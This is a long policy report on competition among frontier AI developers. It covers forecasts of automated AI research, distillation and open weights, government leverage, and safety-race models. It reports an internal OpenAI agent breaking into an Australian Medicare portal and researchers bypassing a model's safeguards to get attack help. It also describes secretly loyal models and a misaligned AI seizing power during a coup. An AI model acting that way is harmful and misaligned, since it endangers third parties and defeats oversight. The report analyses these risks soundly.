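METR's estimate led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, to change its predictions sharply. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly shorter timelines. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.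 Previously, even the group's most bullish member had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. The trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027, and the trend in employees' reported speed-ups gives mid-2028. The group interprets METR's results to mean that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. When it keeps only the simulations that match that figure, its full model gives February 2027.

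The methods agree fairly well, but nearly all the new data come from one company. The group's August forecasts had also put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November below 4%. When an uncertain measurement contradicts a model that strongly, the measurement may be wrong as well as the model. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3 times. If AI caused 80% of that, its contribution would be only about 1.2 times, much closer to what the group had expected. The November forecast is a good reason to take the loop seriously, but it only weakly supports any particular year.

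### Could one developer pull decisively ahead?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to estimate how fast the loop could run. They thought that if AI took over AI research and software improvements kept accelerating without more chips, there was about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time.

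Those speeds have very different consequences for a follower six months behind. If capability previously doubled every 12 months, squeezing three years of progress evenly into one would make the six-month gap equivalent to 18 months at the old pace. The leader would have a 2.8-fold advantage, which a well-funded rival might survive. Squeezing ten years into one would make the gap equivalent to five years and the advantage 32-fold, and the same rival could look obsolete even though its models were only six months old.

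Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the prospect of a decisive advantage gives companies a strong incentive to remove humans from the research process. Human review takes time, and that delay matters more as the rest of the research speeds up. A developer that kept careful review while its rivals dropped it could lose its lead.

The need for experiments slows the loop. In Cotra's formula, ten times the labor with the same compute produces discoveries only 3.2 times as fast, and a hundred times the labor produces them ten times as fast. The formula also favors developers with more compute. A newcomer with equally good AI researchers but a quarter of the leader's experimental compute would make discoveries half as fast as the leader.

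Among the four largest developers, the difference would be much smaller. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI had about 1.7 times as much compute as Meta at the end of 2025. If both devoted the same share of their compute to experiments, OpenAI would make discoveries only about 30% faster. AI-assisted research could therefore put a small group of developers ahead of the rest without giving any member a decisive lead.

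Ideas can also leak. Korinek and Vipra note that most developers shared their findings about model design quite freely until ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and have since become more secretive. But Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. If capability was doubling every two months, a leak that cut a rival's lag from six months to three would reduce the leader's advantage from 8 times to about 2.8 times.

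The leader might also have little time before a rival automates AI research too. According to a joint statement published by Clark, whose signatories include the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, the world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If two of them did so a month apart and each then doubled its capability every two months, the first would be 1.4 times as capable as the second. A six-month gap gives the same advantage when capability doubles once a year.

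## What lets followers catch up?

OpenAI's large lead of 2023 was gone by November 2024. Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers that had surpassed the original GPT-4 by then, and the best models had become hard to tell apart. In ratings from a website where people choose the better of two models' answers, they found that people would prefer OpenAI's best model to Google's about 55% of the time and to fourth-placed Anthropic's about 58% of the time. People would prefer it to the original GPT-4 about 71% of the time, so OpenAI had kept improving, but its rivals had improved faster.

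The OECD found similar turnover over a longer period. Models last only a few months on its frontier of quality and price, which includes cheap models as well as the most capable ones. The number of developers on that frontier rose from 2 to 8 in about three years. The total number of developers offering language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026.

### How far behind the followers are

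Open-weight models are the easiest followers to measure, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model on each day and measures how long ago closed models reached that level. From January to May 2026, the average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI had earlier found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

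Estimates for particular skills are mostly longer. They come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and a British government institute, whose finding Semafor reports in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Skill | Estimate made in | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | May 2026 | 4–6 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
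| Visual and spatial reasoning | September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |

The true lag is probably longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models 4–6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test by training on similar tasks.

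Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between Chinese models and the US frontier is similar. It has averaged seven months since 2023, according to another Epoch AI analysis, *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that the gap opens and closes in cycles, opening when a developer builds a new kind of model and closing as others work out how to build one. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. They took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which Cloutier and colleagues treat as the start of the era of AI agents. By their calculation, catching up takes half as long in each era as in the one before.

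This is compatible with the fairly steady lag that Epoch AI reports, because the leaders keep improving while followers catch up with an older model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index in June 2026, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but by then Claude Fable 5 had scored 60.

### Falling costs, published ideas and departing staff

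Falling costs help every follower. According to the OECD, quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Competition may explain part of the fall, but better chips and methods also make it cheaper to train a model of a given quality.

Falling costs alone would leave a poor follower well behind. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's budget for compute. Each dollar goes three times as far every year, and the follower's budget also triples, so the amount of effective training it can afford grows ninefold a year. The time it needs to reach the leader's present level is

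log(10) / log(9) = 1.05 years.

The leader gets the same savings, and if its budget grows as fast as the follower's, the follower stays about a year behind. To get closer, the follower needs something that helps it more than it helps the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to several ways of catching up.

Published research can take a well-funded follower to the frontier. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI used it to take the lead. Unpublished methods also spread once others know a result is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

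Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas closes much of the gap for poorer developers. Leaders can read followers' papers too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying has not saved them the cost of finding out what works.

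Staff who change employer bring knowledge that papers leave out. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in March 2024 it briefly had the top-rated model. But Anthropic also had wealthy backers, and researchers often move to companies that pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff who leave a leading lab can therefore help a well-funded challenger reach the frontier, but a poorly funded one may lose as many good researchers as it gains.

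### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps followers more than leaders because a leader has no stronger rival to learn from. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model (the teacher), keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model (the student) to produce similar ones.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They then trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. A team with such a collection can reuse it without paying for the answers again.

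A much smaller student loses some of its teacher's abilities. Epoch AI cites results for Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on a test of difficult science questions, while its teacher scored 97% and 72%. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Distillation also cannot fully replace reinforcement learning, which takes compute.

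Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed by several times, but probably not ten times. In the earlier hypothetical example, a fivefold reduction would shrink the tenfold gap to a twofold one and cut the lag from about a year to about four months. Distillation could thus keep a follower close behind without taking it to the frontier.

### How much does distillation explain?

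On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of "industrial-scale" distillation. In an advisory quoted in Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*, the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They added that the Chinese government probably knew. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement".

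China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run *Global Times*). The American agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate but object to using it to extract restricted capabilities (*NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, Intelligence Community News). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models. At talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, AsiaOne reports.

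An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The timing does not fit Washington's explanation well. The alleged campaigns began by late 2024, but Epoch AI estimated a slightly longer open-weight lag in 2026 than before. Distillation may instead have stopped the gap from widening as American developers bought more compute. Nobody has published a breakdown that would settle the question, but distillation probably explains much of how such poorly funded developers stay so close.

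### Can developers prevent it?

OpenAI and Anthropic have cut off developers they suspect of distillation. Enforcing this is difficult because a developer can spread its questions across many accounts. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to figures cited by Lawfare. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many ordinary business customers could exceed.

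Safeguards against distillation may be starting to work. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not, partly because of better protection, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It released GLM-5.4 that month instead. The company says a new design lets this model match others roughly three to four times its size, so it also has ways to improve without distillation.

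Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Blocking access therefore works well only if every developer near the frontier does it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House plans to share information with American developers and help them coordinate.

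Chip restrictions are harder to get around with distillation, because the student model still needs compute. An American rule that took effect on November 19 limits Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing in overseas data centers. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

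### Why a leader may open its own model

Followers gain far more from a model's published weights than from distillation, because they can run and modify the model itself. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published variants of Qwen models.

In the November 2026 version of their model, Xu and colleagues explain why an established developer might choose openness for its own benefit. A software company adapts the developer's AI model for its customers before a rival AI model appears. Publishing more makes the developer's AI model easier to adapt now, but some of that material also makes the rival's easier to adapt later. Meanwhile, the software company gains experience that is useful only with the AI model it already has.

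Suppose adapting either model in the second period costs $20 million before any savings, and both developers charge the same fee. If experience saves $6 million on the old model and published tools save $4 million on the rival's, the software company stays. If the established developer publishes everything and the saving on the rival's model rises to $12 million, the software company leaves. Xu and colleagues find three strategies:

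- **Harvest.** If experience is worth little, keeping the customer would cost too much. The developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and lets the customer leave later.
- **Defend.** If experience is worth more, the developer keeps the high fee but publishes less, so that switching remains expensive.
- **Dominate.** If experience is worth a great deal, the developer charges a low fee to encourage heavy use. If that use raises the saving from experience to $10 million, the developer can publish tools that save $9 million on the rival's model and still keep the customer.

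A law requiring full openness can therefore backfire. A developer that would otherwise choose the third strategy can no longer keep its customers, so it raises its fee, and software companies may invest less in adapting its model. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap when the early harm outweighs the later benefit. The trap can disappear if experience with one model also helps with another.

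Meta had other reasons to be open. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising and was late to language models, so giving away its Llama models cost little and won it a following. But Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, when it was only about three points behind OpenAI's best released model on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before releasing GPT-5, which scored about nine points higher. A follower may stop publishing its weights once it catches up, and a leader can publish a weaker model while keeping its best one closed. The weights they do publish help other developers stay close behind but don't give them a frontier model.

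### New names and wealthy backers

Korinek and Vipra's four top-ranked developers in November 2024 were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Cloud suppliers had funded OpenAI and Anthropic, Alphabet owned DeepMind, and Elon Musk had founded xAI after co-founding OpenAI. New developers had reached the top, but very rich companies or individuals had backed all four.

A new developer can make different decisions from established companies even when they fund it. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its increasingly commercial direction, and investors such as Amazon and Google do not necessarily control what Anthropic builds. Chinese developers are more independent of American owners, although Alibaba is itself a giant and Moonshot depends on foreign data centers. Turnover among models is good evidence that no developer has locked in the market for models, but much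 weaker evidence that control over money and computing has spread.

### If the best models stayed private

All these estimates of lag start from a model's release. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. If a leader waits four months to release a model and followers need another four to match it, the followers are eight months behind what the leader can use internally.

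Permanently withholding the best models would hurt followers more. They could not distill these models without access to them, and they might not learn that a new method worked. A leader could also sell access only to selected customers, which the OECD warns could favor large established companies in areas such as cloud computing and finance. Open-weight developers would lose a source of training data, so their models might improve more slowly.

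Without distillation, followers would still benefit from cheaper computing, their own research and staff who left the leader. In the earlier example, a follower would be about a year behind instead of four months. If capability doubled every two months, the leader would go from being 4 times as capable as the follower to about 64 times.

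## How would entrenched developers limit what governments can change?

If rivals can't catch a leading developer, governments have to correct its mistakes, and they may recognize those mistakes too late. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows yet which of its effects will be harmful. Once the harm is clear, so many people rely on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gave the example of an early twentieth-century British royal commission, which thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

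Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 caseworkers. If AI agents take over a tenth of the cases and the staff shrinks to 900, an order to stop using the agents would raise each caseworker's load by 11%, which would be a nuisance. If the agents take over nine-tenths of the cases and only 100 caseworkers remain, the same order would raise each caseworker's load tenfold and could stop benefit payments.

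Any widely used technology creates this problem, whoever sells it. An entrenched developer makes it worse because it has both the motive and the means to resist change.

### How market position becomes political power

The US military offers a real example of how dependence limits a government, as in the case of the benefits agency. It began using Claude in operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon declared Claude a significant security risk but allowed up to 180 days to remove it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that in May, government lawyers defended that decision in court while other officials were working out how to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyberattacks. The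 180 days were an upper limit, so they are only rough evidence of how much the military relied on Claude.

Developers also know more about their systems than regulators do. Governments have narrowed this gap for models that developers submit for testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and a British institute both test frontier models before release. But neither can examine a model or an incident that a developer keeps to itself.

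Money buys influence over elections and legislation. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that wants stronger safeguards. Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Developers could spend much more, since $125 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. For now, AI companies are partly paying to oppose one another, but a single dominant developer would face no such opposition from within the industry. Data centers also give developers local influence, because politicians want to keep the jobs and tax revenue they bring.

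A government may also hesitate to act against a developer whose failure would damage the economy. Anthropic has irrevocably promised to pay cloud companies and chipmakers $441 billion, and a ban that stopped its sales would put those payments at risk. Governments faced a similar problem with large banks in 2008 and rescued many of them.

Finally, a developer can withhold its service or move. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its new image-handling Llama models in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer would find it much harder to leave its home country. It cannot move its data centers, many of its staff would not want to go, and the government could block exports of its chips and models.

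### The June order to withdraw two models

The US government used its export powers against Anthropic in June 2026. On June 9, the company had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, a Commerce Department letter barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that it would disable both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, after a 19-day suspension.

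The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to demonstrate an attack. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, says the government first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. On either account, Anthropic withdrew the model only after the government ordered it to, and did so within hours of the order.

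Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Beyond this fix, the company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them and a significant amount of compute for government research.

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Commerce probably used a letter that imposes an export license requirement immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. Export rules had not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access. A contributor to the Harvard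 Law Review's blog calls the existing rules a strained fit.

No court settled the question, because Anthropic obeyed and then negotiated. A writer for Just Security, a law and policy website, had expected courts to block any mandatory licensing scheme without a basis in statute. That protection is of little use to a developer that cannot wait for a ruling. Anthropic had good reason to settle quickly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government also had a reason to settle, since, as Rozenshtein points out, a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Economic importance therefore gave Anthropic some protection, but not enough to keep its models available.

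The June 2 executive order on AI expressly ruled out a mandatory license for new models, but the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government's actions since April amount to one. The government asked OpenAI, too, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). A developer that has just seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will find it hard to treat such a request as voluntary.

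### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon had less success in changing Anthropic's terms. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with it in July 2025 but prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and in March Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* says the Pentagon had never before applied that label to an American company.

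Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. In the *Anthropic v. DOW summary judgment order* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, since they had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic immediately after acting against it.

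On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority found ample support for the view that Claude's continued use posed a national security risk. The same court had refused to suspend the designation in April, describing the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company's finances, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges were unwilling to manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported.

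The Pentagon can therefore stop using Claude and keep its contractors from using it on military work, but it could not make Anthropic accept its terms. The $200 million contract gave the Pentagon little leverage as a customer, because it was worth little more than one day's revenue at the rate Anthropic was earning in July 2026. As developers grow, governments will have less leverage over them as customers, even if governments' legal powers stay the same.

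Whether that is bad depends on whose judgment should prevail. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses. A general cannot rely on a system that may refuse an order. But Congress has passed few rules about the use of AI in war or surveillance. Until it passes more, allowing "all lawful uses" leaves many decisions to whoever runs the Pentagon.

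### A developer's draft of the law

Anthropic has also tried to shape the law. On October 16 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to have a license, and it would have overridden some state laws. The government could have blocked a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

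Under such a law, the Commerce Department would have had to persuade a judge before removing Fable 5, and the evidence it had in June would probably not have been enough. The requirement would prevent arbitrary orders, which Anthropic had reason to fear. But a government that must wait until a catastrophe is imminent can act only at the late stage Collingridge warned about, when many people already rely on the model. A lower standard of proof with quick court review would also guard against arbitrary orders, but would let the government act sooner.

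The episode is evidence of Anthropic's influence, but not of control. The company had the expertise to draft a detailed bill and enough access to circulate it privately. After the criticism, it called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If the bill had stayed confidential, its critics would have had less time to respond.

### Countries that only buy the service

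The United States could command Anthropic because the company's headquarters, most of its senior staff and its models are under American jurisdiction. A country that only buys AI services can regulate sales within its borders, fine a local subsidiary or stop buying, but it cannot easily inspect a foreign developer's records or order the developer to keep a service running.

A government's strongest leverage over an entrenched developer is access to the country's market, which matters more the larger the market is. If a country brings a developer $100 million in profit a year and a new safety rule would cost $150 million a year to follow, the developer does better by leaving. If a bloc of countries worth $1 billion in annual profit adopts the same rule at the same cost, the developer does better by complying. The European Commission could order Meta to open WhatsApp to rival assistants partly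 because Meta would lose so much by leaving Europe.

Australia's experience shows how little a smaller buyer may know about a developer's systems. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but did not notify the government until September 10, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when he met the acting prime minister in early September.

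OpenAI sent its notice to a public tips inbox that staff checked once a day. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The agency took five days to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident only after nine. Australia was responsible for those delays, but they were short compared with the 29 days or more that OpenAI waited after documenting the breach. The government could not have shortened that wait because it did not know about the breach.

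Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to Altman about the Medicare breach and described it in a speech at the United Nations, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026). Australia set up a taskforce and now plans an AI safety law for 2027, which could require developers to report such incidents promptly and fine those that don't. But officials would still depend on OpenAI to notice what its agents had done, because OpenAI holds the records.

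A buyer also depends on the developer's home government. Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, as CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, points out, but British users still lost access when Washington objected. Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, concludes that countries such as India need AI under their own control. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the order may have reflected a real security concern and that Europeans should not see it as a deliberate kill switch against them. Americans lost access too, which supports Christakis's reading. But a foreign hospital that relied on the model would have lost it whatever Washington's motive.

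Such orders do some harm to the host government's own interests. An industry source told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI. The risk of losing these customers restrains the government only if they have alternatives. Open-weight models are one alternative, and nobody can switch them off remotely, but they are several months behind the frontier and many of the best ones come from China.

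### Could a few people use AI to seize power?

In all these cases, officials, judges, employees and customers could still obstruct one another. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research group Forethought, considers what happens if AI makes most of those people unnecessary. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and coups have failed because soldiers refused. A leader with capable AI systems might need very few people.

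The report describes three things that could make such a coup possible:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems built to obey that person, even when an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** A company executive or a few engineers could train a model to appear neutral while serving them. If developers used that model to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and the military might later adopt one of them.
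- **Exclusive access.** A small group could use models that nobody else has to plan strategy, attack computer systems or design weapons.

A group with these advantages could stage a military coup, build its own armed force of robots and drones, or gradually dismantle the checks on an elected government. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene.

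The argument assumes that AI will surpass human experts in skills such as cyberattack and military planning, and that armed forces will let it operate with little human involvement. Exclusive access also requires a wide gap between the leader and everyone else. A lead of a few months might be enough if AI were improving very fast and the leader kept its best model private. If the gap were too small, rivals with similar models could help defend the government.

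A plotter would also have to trust the AI. If developers cannot reliably control their models, a model might refuse to help, report the plot or pursue its own aims. A reader commenting on the online version of *AI-enabled coups* thinks a coup attempt would make it much easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to rely on it and would have few people to keep it in check. A lack of reliable control therefore makes a human coup less likely to succeed, but does not make an attempt any safer.

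Secret loyalties would be hard to create while many engineers work on each model and outside testers examine it. That protection weakens if AI takes over most of the research and fewer people understand the training process. Armed forces tend to adopt new systems slowly, unless they fear that an enemy will adopt them first. An AI-enabled coup therefore looks unlikely with today's models. But the danger depends on several changes that developers and governments are already pursuing, so waiting for a failed attempt before requiring safeguards would be unwise.

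### When the government is the greater danger

Concentration can make governments stronger. The Commerce Department removed Fable 5 with a single letter because one company ran the model and could switch it off. The department could not have recalled an open-weight model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Inspectors can also watch five large developers more closely than fifty small ones. Whether having fewer developers would make AI safer overall is a separate question.

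The same ease of control lets an administration reward its friends and punish its critics. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power" for whichever administration inherits it. The events of 2026 partly support that warning. Judge Lin found unlawful retaliation, Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. This does not establish that Commerce acted to punish Anthropic. Officials may have been sincerely worried about the flaw, but outsiders cannot tell without published standards.

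So far, there is more evidence that Washington can override frontier developers than that they can defy it. This is because several companies offer similar models. The Pentagon could drop Claude because it could buy from OpenAI, Google or others. If Anthropic had been the only capable supplier, officials would have had to accept its terms or use the law to take control. Judge Lin's order mentions possible use of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to put national defense first. Greater dependence on an entrenched developer may therefore give a government more reason to take it over.

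## Does a concentrated frontier make AI safer?

A government can command a few developers more easily than many, as the order against Fable 5 showed. People who favor concentration on safety grounds usually also expect developers with fewer rivals to feel less pressure to skip precautions. Critics reply that a mistake by a developer everyone depends on would hurt everyone.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

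*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

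A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures hostility. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams don't know each other's capability or their own. Both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. Now suppose one team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

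- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains ε × es/μ.
- In the half of cases that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/2.

The gain and the loss balance when the safety level s is μ/(2e). If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

With n teams, each wins only one time in n, so a team that cuts safety by ε expects to lose only ε/n, while its gain stays the same. In equilibrium, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ = e, five teams each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. More hostility (a higher e) also lowers s, because beating a rival is worth more. A higher μ raises s, because skill then matters more than the speed gained by skipping precautions.

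The calculation changes if everyone can see that the leader is ahead by Δ. The follower can still win by cutting its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety level, but doing so is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e. Against a bitter rival (e = 1), the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.8 with a lead of 0.8, but only 0.1 with a lead of 0.1.

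With μ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams skip precautions in this case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

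### What later models change

In the original model, the slightest advantage guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* relaxes that assumption and finds that races are usually less dangerous when a small lead counts for less. In its model, rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart and more when they learn that they are close, so secrecy does not reliably make races safer.

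Racing can be harmful even when firms can respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research. Suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research. Racing is then worse for both if it carries more than about a 10% yearly risk of a disaster that ends all profits. In their model, firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and either outcome is possible in between. Holding back is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival reacts.

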